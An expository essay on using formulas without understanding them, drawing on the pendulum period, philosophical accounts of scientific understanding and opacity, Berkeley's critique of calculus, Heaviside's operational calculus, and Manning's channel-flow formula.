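# Whether People Can Use Equations They Do Not Understand

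## Using an equation and understanding it

Many people who use equations cannot explain where they come from or why they work. A nurse calculating a dose and a physicist running a simulation both rely on formulas that other people devised, and the answers are usually good enough to act on. Historians of science have studied cases in which a method worked for decades before anyone could justify it. Philosophers of science began studying understanding in earnest only in the last thirty years or so, and they now also have new cases to study because computers can carry out calculations that no person could follow.

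*Operating* a formula here means putting in the right quantities and getting the right output, whether or not the person knows why it works. *Understanding* it means knowing what its terms stand for, why it holds, and roughly how its results change when conditions change. A person can know some of these things without knowing the others.

### The pendulum formula

The formula for the period of a pendulum is short, and almost every school physics course includes it:

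T = 2π√(L/g)

Here T is the time for one complete swing (there and back), L is the length of the pendulum, and g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.81 metres per second squared at the Earth's surface. Anyone with a calculator can work out that T for a pendulum one metre long is 2π × √(1/9.81), or 2.01 seconds.

Physicists derive the formula from Newton's second law, which equates force with mass times acceleration. When the weight at the end of the pendulum (the bob) hangs at an angle θ from the vertical, gravity pulls it back along its arc with a force of mg sin θ, where m is its mass. The acceleration along the arc is L times the rate at which the angle accelerates. The mass cancels, which leaves

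d²θ/dt² = −(g/L) sin θ

The exact solution of this equation is awkward to work with, so textbooks replace sin θ with θ itself, in radians. The two are nearly equal for small angles. At 7 degrees, for example, θ is 0.1222 and its sine is 0.1219. The simplified equation has the solution θ = θ₀ cos(√(g/L) t), where θ₀ is the angle at which the bob starts. A cosine repeats whenever the quantity inside it grows by 2π, so the swing repeats after a time of 2π/√(g/L). This is the formula, and it does not include the starting angle.

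Now let the bob go from the horizontal, 90 degrees from the vertical. The formula still gives 2.01 seconds, but the true period is about 2.37 seconds, 18% longer. Lima and Arun, in *An accurate formula for the period of a simple pendulum*, set out how to get the exact figure. Conservation of energy fixes the bob's speed at each angle, and adding up the time it spends on each small piece of the arc gives

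T = 4√(L/g) ∫ dφ / √(1 − k² sin²φ), with φ running from 0 to π/2 and k = sin(θ₀/2)

No combination of elementary functions equals this integral, but a computer evaluates it easily. For a one-metre pendulum the results are as follows.

| Starting angle | Textbook formula | Exact period | Formula falls short by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7° | 2.006 s | 2.008 s | 0.1% |
| 16° | 2.006 s | 2.016 s | 0.5% |
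| 45° | 2.006 s | 2.086 s | 3.8% |
| 90° | 2.006 s | 2.368 s | 15.3% |

(The 15.3% in the last row and the 18% above are the same gap, as a share of the exact period and of the formula's figure.)

The textbook formula has no symbol for the starting angle, so a user who knows only the formula has no reason to suspect that the angle matters. A formula's *domain of validity* is the range of conditions in which it gives acceptably accurate results, and the user has to learn it from somewhere else.

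The acceptable error depends on the job. Lima and Arun use 0.1%, the typical error of a stopwatch measurement, which limits the formula's domain to swings of up to about 7 degrees. They note that students in undergraduate laboratories rarely keep their swings that small. Clockmakers have to be stricter because the errors add up. *Finding the period of a simple pendulum* (2018) shows that at a starting angle of 45 degrees, the formula is off by half a period after about 13 swings, so it predicts that the bob is at the far end of its arc when it is actually back where it started. The pendulums of antique astronomical clocks swing through less than 1.5 degrees.

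The derivation assumes a weightless, rigid rod and no air, as well as a small angle. Lima and Arun tested the wide-angle periods with a 400-gram lead cylinder, which interrupted a laser beam each time it passed the lowest point. Nylon cord stretched too much under this weight, so they used cotton sewing thread. They made the thread one and a half metres long to keep the bob slow and the drag small. Their timings up to 90 degrees were closer to the exact curve than two earlier sets of measurements.

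### Four things a user may lack

A person who uses this formula without fully understanding it may not know how it is derived, what its terms mean, why it holds, or when it applies. These gaps are separate and have different consequences.

Not knowing the derivation does the least harm in everyday use. Most people who once followed the steps above have forgotten them, and their answers are no worse. But they can no longer check the formula for themselves or see what went into it. The replacement of sin θ with θ appears in the derivation but not in the result, so a person who knows the derivation can tell with little extra work when the formula is valid.

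Not knowing what the terms mean is more serious, because it can stop a person from using the formula at all. L, for instance, is the distance from the pivot to the bob's centre of mass, but a user may easily mistake it for the length of the thread. If a bob ten centimetres tall hangs from 95 centimetres of thread, its centre is a metre below the pivot, and a user who enters 0.95 gets a period 2.5% too short. That is a bigger error than the small-angle assumption causes at 30 degrees. Lima and Arun preferred a cylinder to a sphere partly because its centre of mass is easier to locate. Similarly, someone who has memorised 9.81 as part of the formula, rather than as the value of g on Earth, will calculate a period of 2.01 seconds for a one-metre pendulum on the Moon, where gravity is about a sixth as strong and the period is nearly five seconds.

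It is easy to confuse a formula's derivation with the reason it holds. A student may reproduce the whole derivation in an exam and still be unable to explain why the starting angle drops out of the pendulum formula. The explanation needs no calculus. Near the bottom of the arc, gravity's pull back towards the centre grows in proportion to the distance from it, so a bob that starts twice as far out moves twice as fast and arrives at the same moment. The mass drops out for a similar reason. Gravity pulls twice as hard on a bob with twice the mass, but that bob is also twice as hard to accelerate. Someone who understands this can also predict that wide swings will take longer than the formula gives, because at wide angles the pull grows more slowly than the distance.

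People often know the domain of validity without knowing the rest. A clock repairer who has learned to keep the swing narrow will never run into the 18% error, even if he has never seen the derivation. The opposite is just as common, judging by what Lima and Arun report of student laboratories, where students learn the derivation and then time swings well outside the range it covers.

A more accurate formula does not necessarily bring more understanding. In 1749 Bernoulli found that multiplying the textbook period by 1 + θ₀²/16 keeps the error within 0.1% for amplitudes up to 41 degrees. Lima and Arun's formula, which multiplies the textbook period by −ln(a)/(1 − a), where a = cos(θ₀/2), stays within 0.1% up to 74 degrees. But the logarithm corresponds to nothing in the motion of a pendulum. It appears because Lima and Arun replaced a gently curving function inside the exact integral with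 a straight line, and integrating the result gives a logarithm. Someone who switches to this formula can use it over a much wider range of amplitudes, but loses some of the insight into why the answer comes out as it does.

### What it means to understand an equation

Paul Dirac, one of the founders of quantum mechanics, said that he understood what an equation meant if he could figure out the characteristics of its solution "without actually solving it". The remark is known from a passage by Richard Feynman, another theoretical physicist, which *Paul Dirac* (2015) reprints. Feynman added that physical understanding of this kind is imprecise and unmathematical, but essential for a physicist.

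*Feynman 1947 letter on path integral for the Dirac equation* (Jacobson, 2024) transcribes a letter in which Feynman told a former classmate, Theodore Welton, that he wanted to understand the ideas of theoretical physics "not just in a mathematical way". He complained that too many physicists had correct equations "without understanding them". By understanding, he meant only seeing some of the equations' qualitative consequences without solving them in detail. He was struggling at the time with Dirac's equation for the electron, which he could write down and calculate with but, by his own standard, did not yet understand.

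The pendulum's exact equation, the one with sin θ in it, allows such foresight without being solved. The length L, in metres, and gravitational acceleration g, in metres per second squared, combine into seconds only as √(L/g), so a pendulum four times as long must take twice as long to swing from any given starting angle. If the pendulum has a rigid rod and starts close to 180 degrees, the bob is almost balanced upside down and stays near the top for a while before it falls. The closer it starts to the top, the longer it stays there, so the period must grow without limit. A person who can reason like this would know that the period can't be 2.01 seconds for every swing.

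In *A contextual approach to scientific understanding*, the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks (2005) turned the physicists' standard into a general criterion. On their account, a theory is intelligible to scientists in a given context if they can recognise its characteristic qualitative consequences without doing exact calculations. Intelligibility therefore depends on the users' skills as well as the theory, so a theory that is intelligible to one generation may not be to another. Someone trained to think in terms of energy may see at once what a pendulum will do, while a colleague trained to think in terms of forces has to work it out. De Regt also denied that a theory must be picturable to be intelligible. In *Space-time Visualisation and the Intelligibility of Physical Theories*, he treated pictures as one useful tool among several and drew on the views of Werner Heisenberg,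 whose quantum mechanics was hard to picture.

De Regt developed the account in a 2017 book, which distinguishes understanding a theory from understanding a phenomenon. Understanding a theory means being able to use it. Understanding a phenomenon requires an explanation that is based on an intelligible theory, fits the evidence and does not contradict itself. *Understanding Scientific Understanding*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, praises the book but points out several gaps. De Regt's criterion for intelligibility gives only a sufficient condition, so a theory might be intelligible without meeting it. More seriously, a just-so story, an explanation made up to suit the case, could apparently pass all his tests, and it is hard to see why it should count as understanding.

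That worry leads towards a rival view, that understanding depends on having the right explanation. *Understanding Physics* (2021) summarises the version that the philosopher J. D. Trout put forward in 2002. Scientists have often felt sure that they understood something when their explanation was wrong, and they could not tell from the feeling that it was. Trout concluded that a sense of understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for actual understanding, which depends on an explanation that is correct or approximately correct. The philosopher Kareem Khalifa later gave a similar definition, that a person understands why something happens if they know what correctly explains it.

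De Regt and Dieks's criterion for understanding is an ability that other people can test, not just a feeling, but their view and Trout's can still disagree about particular people. A person might expect wide swings to take longer but believe that air resistance is the cause. Asked about a pendulum in an ordinary room, this person gives the right qualitative answer every time and seems to have a good feel for the equation. But they would wrongly expect the effect to vanish in a vacuum chamber, where the 90-degree swing would still take 2.37 seconds. On Trout's view, this person never understood the pendulum. A defender of de Regt and Dieks can reply that the person was never drawing consequences from the theory, which seems right, though an examiner who asked only about ordinary rooms would not find that out.

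A student could memorise the correct explanation of an equation and still be unable to use it to predict anything. If understanding requires only knowing the explanation, it is hard to say what this student lacks, but Dirac's remark describes it directly. It seems sensible to us to require both knowing why a formula holds and knowing roughly how its results change, as in the definition of understanding given earlier.

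### Opacity

Philosophers call a process opaque when the person relying on it cannot see how it gets from input to output. Paul Humphreys brought the idea into the philosophy of computer simulation in a 2004 book. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) quotes the central passage, in which Humphreys calls many simulations "epistemically opaque" because people cannot directly inspect and verify most of the steps between the initial state and the final one.

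Humphreys's 2004 book used one term for two kinds of opacity, which he separated in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009). A process is *epistemically opaque* to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all the elements of it that matter for knowledge. It is *essentially* opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all.

The weaker definition is easy to satisfy, since not knowing a single relevant element is enough. It also applies to a particular person at a particular time, so the derivation of the pendulum formula may be opaque to a student in September but not in June. Which elements count as relevant can vary too. Humphreys notes that one mathematician may regard a step in a proof as part of the justification while another finds it too trivial to matter. San Pedro, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, argues that opacity comes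 in degrees, which fits the pendulum example better than a yes-or-no definition.

Humphreys holds that the stronger definition applies to most computer simulations, because their computations are too fast and complex for any person or group to retrace. His opponents, Roman Frigg and Julian Reiss, answered with the example of a double pendulum, in which a second pendulum hangs from the bob of the first. Its equations are so difficult that only a computer can solve them, numerically and step by step. Yet the symbols still stand for lengths, masses and angles, as they do for a single pendulum, so Frigg and Reiss saw no new philosophical problem. Humphreys replied that knowing what the symbols stand for is only part of applying an equation, and that people could no longer follow the steps from equation to prediction. Both sides seem partly right, since the user of the double pendulum equations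 knows what the terms mean but can't follow how the computer reaches the answer.

Humphreys also allowed that if mathematicians found an exact solution to such a model, the opacity between the model and its application would disappear. Essential opacity is therefore a property of a particular computation, and people may still reach the same result by another method that they can follow.

A formula is *locally* opaque if its user cannot explain it but someone else can, and *generally* opaque if nobody can. The pendulum formula is only locally opaque, since many people cannot explain it but others can. Doboszewski and Elder similarly distinguish opacity that affects only some users from opacity that affects all of them equally. They cite three sources of opacity that the sociologist Jenna Burrell identified in 2016: scale and complexity, technical illiteracy, and corporate or state secrecy.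 Illiteracy and secrecy produce local opacity, which training or court-ordered disclosure could remove. Scale and complexity can produce general opacity. General opacity need not be essential, though, since someone may later explain a formula that nobody can explain now.

Someone who uses a locally opaque formula can ask an expert where it stops working, but users of a generally opaque formula have to find its limits by testing, because no expert knows them. Doboszewski and Elder think testing can be enough where independent methods check the results.

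People can understand a formula without understanding the process that produced it. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, make this distinction for neural networks, which are programs that adjust many internal weights until their predictions fit a set of examples. *Prediction opacity* means not knowing what patterns the finished network has encoded, while *learning opacity* means not knowing why the weights changed as they did during training. Even the designers, who can inspect every weight at every step, face learning opacity. Stein and Raidl trace it to features such as sensitivity to the starting weights, and suspect that some of it cannot be eliminated, because removing those features would change how the networks learn.

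With neural networks, people usually understand neither how a result was found nor why it holds, but with short formulas they may understand one without the other. Suppose a program searched through thousands of timings of a pendulum's narrow swings and printed T = 2π√(L/g). Even if nobody could retrace the search, a physicist could derive the formula in a few minutes and say where it fails, just as if a person had found it. Conversely, a technician who fits a curve with six coefficients to a table of measured periods can explain every step of the arithmetic but may have no idea why the coefficients have those values. This is usual with an *empirical formula*, which people choose because it fits measurements, without deriving it from a theory.

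### Appreciation

*Appreciation* is the judgement that a formula or proof is valuable, deep or beautiful. It is separate from use because a stopwatch can show whether somebody has used the pendulum formula correctly, but no comparable test shows whether somebody is right to admire it. A person may also use a formula every working day without appreciating it. People disagree about whether somebody can admire a formula without understanding it. In a 1964 lecture excerpted in *Richard P. Feynman (1918-1988) on understanding of the nature*, Feynman thought it difficult to convey the deepest beauty of nature to people who do not know mathematics.

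## Infinitesimals and Heaviside's operators, used before they were justified

Newton and Leibniz developed the calculus in the second half of the seventeenth century, and mathematicians and astronomers relied on it for well over a century before anyone gave it a sound logical basis. In the 1880s and 1890s, the English physicist Oliver Heaviside also lacked a rigorous justification when he solved problems in telegraphy by treating the instruction "differentiate" as if it were a number. In both cases the results were generally right, and critics objected to the reasoning.

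### Berkeley's objection

Calculus finds how fast one quantity changes with another, such as x² with x. In Newton's version, x grows by a small increment, written o, so x² becomes (x + o)² = x² + 2xo + o². The growth in x² is therefore 2xo + o². Dividing this by o, the growth in x, gives 2x + o. Newton then let the increment vanish, which leaves 2x. When x is 3, x² is growing six times as fast as x.

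The philosopher George Berkeley objected in *The Analyst* (1734) that the last step treats o as zero after the division has assumed it is not. He thought it too plain to need proof that anyone who makes an assumption during a demonstration and later rejects it must also give up everything they derived from it. By this rule, the 2x should disappear along with the increment, because it came from assuming a real increment. Setting o to zero from the start doesn't help, because then neither quantity grows and there is nothing to divide. Berkeley addressed the book to an "infidel mathematician" and remarked that nobody would accept such an argument in divinity.

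Berkeley accepted the results of the calculus. To explain how bad reasoning could produce them, he argued that its users made two errors that cancelled out. His example was the tangent to a parabola. On the curve y² = 4x, take the point where x = 1 and y = 2. The task is to find the distance along the x-axis from x = 1 back to where the tangent crosses the axis. By similar triangles, this distance is y times a step dx, divided by the amount the tangent rises across that step.

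With a step of 1.25, which is far from infinitely small, the curve rises by 1, from 2 to 3, while the tangent rises by 1.25. The first error is to use the curve's rise in place of the tangent's, which makes the divisor 0.25 too small. The second is to calculate the curve's rise with the calculus rule 2y dy = 4 dx, which omits a dy² term and gives 1.25 instead of 1, making the divisor 0.25 too large. The errors cancel, so dividing 2 × 1.25 by 1.25 gives 2, the correct distance. Berkeley showed that the two errors are equal whatever the size of the step, and concluded that the smallness of the neglected quantities was not the reason the method worked.

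Berkeley's proof takes the position of the tangent from the ancient geometer Apollonius. *George Berkeley*, a scathing Bar-Ilan University web page, calls this circular because determining the tangent is equivalent to calculating the derivative, and cites a 2011 analysis by Kirsti Andersen. This objection weakens Berkeley's explanation of why the calculus works, but his complaint about the increment doesn't depend on that explanation.

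Nineteenth-century mathematicians, among them Cauchy and Weierstrass, answered that complaint by never setting o to zero. They defined the derivative of x² as the number that 2x + o approaches as o approaches zero. For any margin, however small, 2x + o is within that margin of 2x whenever o is close enough to zero but not equal to it. The derivative was still 2x, but mathematicians could now say when a function has no derivative. For |x|, which is x without its sign, the quotient at zero is 1 for every positive o and −1 for every negative o, so it approaches no single number.

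Berkeley had also considered the reply that the method is justified because its conclusions are true. He wrote that mathematicians who argued this way must "take up with Induction, and bid adieu to Demonstration", which Heaviside was happy to do.

### A circuit solved by algebra

Heaviside left school at 16 and became a telegraph operator. He resigned at 24 and never held a regular job again (Hunt, 2012, *Oliver Heaviside*). For years he worked on electrical theory in his parents' spare room. Telegraph signals are brief, so he needed to know what a current does in the first moments after somebody closes a switch.

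Suppose that a battery of V volts is connected at time zero to a coil with resistance R and inductance L. (Inductance is a coil's tendency to oppose changes in its current.) The resistance takes up a voltage of R times the current i, and the inductance takes up L times the rate at which i changes, so

V = Ri + L di/dt

Heaviside wrote p for d/dt and then handled it like a number:

V = (R + Lp)i, so i = V/(R + Lp)

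This has the form of Ohm's law, with R + Lp in place of the resistance. But it isn't obvious what dividing by an instruction to differentiate could mean. Heaviside gave it a meaning by expanding the fraction in powers of 1/p, using the rule for numbers 1/(1 + u) = 1 − u + u² − …, with u = R/(Lp):

i = (V/R) [R/(Lp) − (R/(Lp))² + (R/(Lp))³ − …]

If p means "differentiate", then 1/p should mean "integrate", and he took the integral from the moment of switching on up to time t. Integrating the constant 1 once gives t, integrating it twice gives t²/2, and integrating it n times gives tⁿ/n!. The expression becomes

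i = (V/R) [Rt/L − (Rt/L)²/2! + (Rt/L)³/3! − …]

The bracket is the standard series for 1 − e^(−Rt/L), so

i = (V/R)(1 − e^(−Rt/L))

With R = 10 ohms, L = 1 henry and V = 10 volts, the current after 0.1 seconds is 1 − e^(−1), or 0.63 amperes. The first five partial sums of the series are 1, 0.5, 0.667, 0.625 and 0.633. Anyone who knows some calculus can check the formula by substituting it into the original equation. The voltage across the inductance is Ve^(−Rt/L) and the voltage across the resistance is V(1 − e^(−Rt/L)), which add up to V. This check does not depend on whether it was legitimate to treat p as a number.

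But the rules of algebra do not determine which steps are safe. One could also expand the fraction in rising powers of p, as (V/R)(1 − Lp/R + …). A constant voltage has no rate of change, so every term after the first disappears and the current comes out as V/R, or 1 ampere, at all times. This value is right in the long run, but it is 58% too high at 0.1 seconds.

Heaviside called R + Lp a resistance operator. A capacitor of capacitance C has the operator 1/(Cp), and such operators combine in series and parallel as resistances do. In *Applying Unrigorous Mathematics*, McCullough-Benner (2022) regards these operators as a conceptual advance as well as a quicker way to calculate, because they extended Ohm's law from steady currents to changing ones in a wide range of circuits.

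### The square root of p

For an infinitely long telegraph cable with resistance r and capacitance c per kilometre, Heaviside's algebra gives the current at the near end as √(cp/r) times the voltage, where p stands for differentiation with respect to time. To get a number from this, he had to take half a derivative of the voltage.

He found out what this meant by solving the problem in another way. For a cable of limited length he could use a Fourier series, which builds up the solution from sine waves. When he let the length grow without limit, the current became V√(c/(πrt)). The two expressions describe the same current, so they can agree only if

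√p **1** = 1/√(πt)

where **1** stands for a quantity that jumps from zero to one at time zero. According to this result the current falls by half each time the elapsed time quadruples. As McCullough-Benner notes, Heaviside admitted that he had no proof that every other route would lead to the same value, but he went on to use it in more general problems. The French mathematician Sylvestre Lacroix had published it by 1819, and Heaviside derived it independently.

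Heat spreads through rock as charge does along such a cable, so the square root of p also appeared in a controversy about the age of the Earth. Lord Kelvin had calculated how long a hot Earth would take to cool until the temperature near its surface rose with depth at the observed rate. Heaviside, in *Electromagnetic Theory* (1899), reached Kelvin's formula in a few lines, and with a starting temperature of 4,000°C it gave 103 million years. He had also explained the method to John Perry, who thought that the Earth's interior might conduct heat better than its crust and found that the age could then be hundreds of times greater. Heaviside was delighted that a practical physicist with no mathematical pretensions had solved the problem so quickly. He thought the usual methods might have taken Perry days and left him with an integral that nobody could evaluate.

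The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old. Kelvin's figure was too low because his physical assumptions were wrong, and a rigorous derivation of the same formula would also have given 103 million years.

### Heaviside's defence

In the same book Heaviside asked whether he should "refuse my dinner because I do not fully understand the process of digestion". Popular accounts such as the University of Houston's *Oliver Heaviside* quote the question as a retort to his detractors but leave out his answer. He wrote that he would not refuse it if he was satisfied with the result, and that a physicist may likewise use unrigorous processes if he satisfies himself "by the application of tests" that his results are accurate. Dead Reckonings' *Heaviside's Operator Calculus* describes how he tested his own work by checking his steps with exhausting numerical calculations and putting his solutions back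 into the original equations.

He went further and called mathematics itself an experimental science. People learn what a straight line is by handling the world, he argued, and the formal definition only records what they already know. He compared himself to an explorer in a country of jungles and precipices, where it would be absurd to insist on a logical route, and left it to others to find easier paths later. Practice had convinced him that his methods worked. He thought people came to understand a theory by gradually fitting its parts together and seeing that they were consistent. On this view, people can come to understand a method by using it before anyone has proved it.

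The comparison with dinner is weaker than it looks because people don't have to make decisions to digest food. Someone who uses Heaviside's operators has to decide what to do at each step, and some steps that look harmless give wrong answers.

### Where the operators fail

Suppose the coil in the circuit above is already carrying 0.4 amperes when the battery is connected. After 0.1 seconds the current is 0.78 amperes, but Heaviside's formula still gives 0.63. The error comes from treating 1/p as the exact reverse of p. Differentiating a current and then integrating the result from time zero recovers only the change since time zero and loses the starting current. As with the pendulum's starting angle, the formula has no symbol for the missing quantity, so a user can't tell from the formula that anything has been left out. Heaviside rarely had this problem because almost all the circuits he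 dealt with carried no current until the switch closed.

Another of his tools, the expansion theorem, fails more visibly. It gives the current directly from the values of p that make the resistance operator zero. In the circuit above there is only one such value, −R/L, and the theorem gives the exponential formula. If two of the values are equal, the theorem requires dividing by zero. Adding a 0.04-farad capacitor in series with the coil is enough to cause this, although Dead Reckonings suggests that it happens only in circuits with a component that supplies energy, such as an amplifier. One remedy is to treat the equal values as slightly unequal and then let the difference shrink to zero, the kind of step Berkeley criticised in the calculus.

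Heaviside declined to state when the theorem holds, writing that it would be useless to attempt a formal statement covering all circumstances and better to learn from practice. He also changed the order of his operators freely, while admitting that this was not always valid, and wrote that "reservations should be learnt by experience."

Heaviside's divergent series, whose terms eventually grow without limit, took even more judgement to use. Dead Reckonings gives two series for the current entering one type of transmission line. At a moment when the true value is 0.1835, the ordinary convergent series needs about thirty terms to get three decimal places right, and some of those terms are larger than 500. The first three terms of the divergent series give 0.1834. Heaviside knew to stop at the smallest term, because after about the eleventh the terms begin to grow and adding them makes the answer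 worse.

### The Laplace transform

The mathematician Thomas Bromwich published a rigorous treatment of Heaviside's operators in 1916, based on integrals of complex numbers. Carson (1926) showed that an operational equation is shorthand for an equation involving an integral. *Notes on the Heaviside Operational Calculus* (1930), a Bell Labs paper, stated that work since Bromwich and K. W. Wagner had removed whatever mystery surrounded the operators.

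The integral that Carson used is now called the Laplace transform. For a function of time f(t), it is

F(s) = ∫ f(t) e^(−st) dt, with t running from 0 to infinity

For each value of s, this multiplies f by a decaying exponential and adds up the result over all later times. Unlike p, s is a genuine number, so the ordinary rules of algebra apply to it. Integration by parts shows that the transform of df/dt is sF(s) − f(0). Differentiating a function therefore amounts to multiplying its transform by s and subtracting the function's starting value. If the current starts at i₀ and its transform is I, the circuit equation becomes

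V/s = RI + L(sI − i₀), so I = (V/s + Li₀)/(R + Ls)

When i₀ is zero, this is Heaviside's expression with s in place of p and an extra factor of 1/s, which is the transform of **1**. When i₀ is 0.4 amperes, it leads to the correct 0.78.

The transform also explains Heaviside's stranger steps. The expansion in powers of 1/p is legitimate because R/(Ls) is less than 1 when s is greater than R/L, and Carson's theorem ensures that only one continuous function of time fits the result. The transform of 1/√(πt) is 1/√s, which equals √s times the transform of **1**, as Heaviside's value for √p requires. McCullough-Benner points out that Laplace transforms do not justify everything Heaviside did, and that some of it was not justified until Laurent Schwartz developed the theory of distributions.

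People who understood the justification often kept using the operators. Harold Jeffreys, a harsh critic of Heaviside's rigour, wrote in 1927 that the operators often gave in one page an answer that took five by ordinary methods. Bromwich told Heaviside in 1919 that he found operators easier to work with and had moved his integrals into footnotes. He advised using the operators only for results that the integrals could also establish. Heaviside replied that he "never could stomach" the integrals and that Bromwich should leave out the rigorous footnotes.

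### The rejected paper

The Royal Society of London printed two parts of Heaviside's work on operators in 1893 and declined the third in 1894. The usual story is that Heaviside invented the operational calculus and British mathematicians rejected it because it lacked rigour. J. L. B. Cooper called this story seriously incorrect in a lecture printed as *Heaviside and the Operational Calculus* (1952). He argued that the calculus was well known in Britain and France before Heaviside was born, and that the rejection "had nothing to do with his use of symbolic methods".

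The first claim is well supported. McCullough-Benner lists Lagrange, Laplace, Cauchy and Boole among the earlier mathematicians who treated differentiation as an algebraic quantity, and notes that they proved more general results than Heaviside did, and more rigorously. *Historical Note on Heaviside's Operational Method* adds Graves and Murphy, and says that Heaviside, who had little access to the literature, did not know Liouville's work on fractional differentiation. Historians disagree about whether any of his techniques were new. His biographer Paul Nahin thinks his main contribution was showing how to apply such methods to real problems in technology.

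Dead Reckonings blames the rejection on Heaviside's cavalier use of divergent series, and McCullough-Benner agrees, citing Cooper's own article. In the second claim, Cooper was therefore denying only that the operators caused the rejection, which leaves open that a lack of rigour did.

The Royal Society's archive supports this reading. The catalogue entry for *Referee's report by William Burnside* (1894) records that Burnside, a mathematician, advised against publication and criticised the mathematical method. It also mentions a Bessel function, one of a family of functions for which Heaviside liked to use divergent series. The Society had already printed two papers that used the operators, so the operators are unlikely to have been the main objection to the third.

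Heaviside's answer also survives. Its entry, *Letter from Oliver Heaviside, on his paper 'On operations in physical mathematics'*, shows that the Society had suggested he withdraw the paper. He rejected the idea that it was not worth printing, but offered to withdraw it and publish elsewhere if the decision stood. A version of the paper later appeared in *Electromagnetic Theory*, where he warned readers that the chapter on generalised differentiation made "no pretence of logical rigour".

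Other people could therefore have explained much of what was opaque to Heaviside in his own methods. A theory of divergent series, for example, was already developing while he worked out his own rules for using such series. But nobody at the time had a single justification for all of his methods.

### A working grasp without a foundation

McCullough-Benner asks why such a loose method worked so well, and notes that nobody has credibly challenged Heaviside's physical results. The philosopher Mark Wilson had attributed the success to luck, because Heaviside happened to choose useful rules that mathematicians later justified. McCullough-Benner argues that the method worked because Heaviside controlled which inferences he allowed himself to draw.

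One example is p applied to **1**, a quantity that jumps from zero to one and then stays there. It has no rate of change except at the instant of the jump, so by the ordinary rules, integrating its rate of change gives 0. But if p and 1/p cancel, as Heaviside's algebra requires, the answer has to be 1. Both arguments look sound, but they contradict each other. Heaviside permitted only the second, and relied on it only while manipulating operators. When he turned the result into a function of time, he went back to ordinary integration. He did not state this as a general principle, and remarked only that the property "has to be remembered sometimes".

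McCullough-Benner calls such restrictions local, because each applies only to certain functions or at a certain stage of the calculation. Many were also ad hoc, since Heaviside added them after a step gave a bad result. He could try doubtful steps freely because he accepted their results only after comparing them with known solutions or with what he knew of the physics.

This seems a better explanation than luck alone, though Heaviside's circumstances did help him. Telegraph problems usually begin with a dead line, the condition under which p and 1/p cancel. He also knew the systems he was working on very well, so he could check his answers against that knowledge, which made it much easier to tell a good step from a bad one.

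McCullough-Benner is mainly concerned with whether Heaviside's reasoning was justified, which is a separate question from whether he understood his calculus. He certainly understood his circuits. When a battery is first connected to a coil, the current changes fast and the Lp term dominates, so the current must start to climb at V/L, or 10 amperes per second in the example. Later the current levels off and only R matters, so it must settle at V/R. Someone who can work this out from the expression R + Lp passes Dirac's test of knowing what the solutions are like without solving the equation.

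Heaviside also had a good practical sense of where his operational calculus worked, which is more than a person needs to use it. But he could not say why a derivative may be treated as a number, and he knew what √p meant only from the problems in which he had worked it out. Understanding, as defined here, includes knowing why a formula holds, so he only partly understood the calculus.

It was also hard to pass on. Perry could learn the rules from Heaviside quickly, but reservations that must be "learnt by experience" take years, and a beginner who knew only the rules would not have known what to avoid. The Laplace transform largely removed this difficulty for circuits like the one above. A student who learns it by rote today may understand it less well than Heaviside understood his operators, but will still get 0.78 amperes for the coil that was already carrying a current, because the rule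 for transforming a derivative includes the starting value.

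## Formulas and structural software in engineering

Heaviside could discard a doubtful step if its result was wrong, but engineers usually have to get the design of a drain or an oil platform right before anyone builds it. Much of their mathematics comes from other people, and few engineers could derive all of it. Tables, design codes, safety margins, tests and review by colleagues make up for some of what they do not know.

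### Manning's formula

Civil engineers use Manning's formula to estimate how fast water flows in an open channel, such as a ditch or a canal:

v = (1/n) R^(2/3) S^(1/2)

Here v is the average speed in metres per second, S is the slope of the channel, and n is a number that represents the roughness of its surface. R is the hydraulic radius, which is the cross-sectional area of the water divided by the length of bed and wall that the water touches in that cross-section. In a rectangular concrete channel two metres wide, with water one metre deep, the area is 2 square metres and the water touches 4 metres of concrete, so R is 0.5 metres. If n is 0.013 and the channel drops one metre per kilometre, then S is 0.001 and

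v = (1/0.013) × 0.630 × 0.0316 = 1.53 metres per second

The channel therefore carries about three cubic metres of water every second.

Physics explains part of this formula, and the rest is empirical. When the flow is steady, the pull of gravity along the slope balances the friction from the bed and walls. The pull is proportional to the area of the water times the slope, and in turbulent flow the friction is roughly proportional to the touched length times v². Setting the two equal makes v proportional to the square root of RS. Manning's formula has R^(2/3) instead of R^(1/2) because it was fitted to measurements, which also supplied the values of n. An engineer who knows the argument can predict that water will flow twice as fast in a channel four times as steep, but needs a measured value of n to predict how fast it will flow over concrete.

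The formula also changes with the units, unlike the pendulum formula, which works equally well in feet if g is in feet too. Engineers who work in feet use the same values of n as everyone else, so they must replace 1/n with 1.49/n. The 1.49 is the cube root of 3.28, the number of feet in a metre, because converting v to feet multiplies the right-hand side by 3.28 and converting R divides it by 3.28^(2/3). Someone who enters R as 1.64 feet and forgets the factor gets 3.4 feet per second, or 1.03 metres per second. That is a third too slow but still a plausible speed for water in a ditch.

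Engineers look up n in a table. The US Federal Highway Administration's table, which the City of Port Colborne reproduces in its drainage calculations, gives 0.013 for an ordinary concrete lining and 0.011 for very smooth concrete. Choosing n is harder for natural streams. The Texas transport department's *Manning's Roughness Coefficient Values* gives a range of 0.050 to 0.080 for a sluggish, weedy reach with deep pools. With the same R and S as before, the speed is between 0.25 and 0.40 metres per second, and the engineer has to judge where in that range a particular stream belongs.

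Engineers also need a source other than the formula to tell them when it applies. Kitsap County's *Manning's Equation for Preliminary Sizing* (2021), part of a drainage manual, restricts the method to stretches of channel with a uniform cross-section, slope and roughness, and assumes that depth and speed stay constant along them. The manual also has charts for common ditches, so a designer can size one without evaluating the formula.

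### Margins, codes and tests

A designer who is unsure of n can choose a pessimistic value. San Diego State University's *Recommended range of values of Manning's n* lists a minimum, a normal and a maximum for each surface. For a corrugated metal storm drain, these are 0.021, 0.024 and 0.030. Using the maximum instead of the normal value reduces the calculated flow by 20%, so the designer specifies a larger drain.

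Structural engineers allow for mistakes by using a safety factor, which is the load that should break a structure divided by the largest load they expect it to carry. With a factor of 1.5, the structure survives even if its real strength is only two-thirds of what the engineers calculated. The margin covers mistakes of any kind, including ones nobody has thought of, but only up to that size.

A design code is a set of written rules for calculating loads and strengths. An engineer who follows one relies on the tests and experience of the people who wrote it, often without knowing what those tests covered. A second engineer who reviews the work can catch mistakes in applying the rules, but both engineers may trust the same faulty rule.

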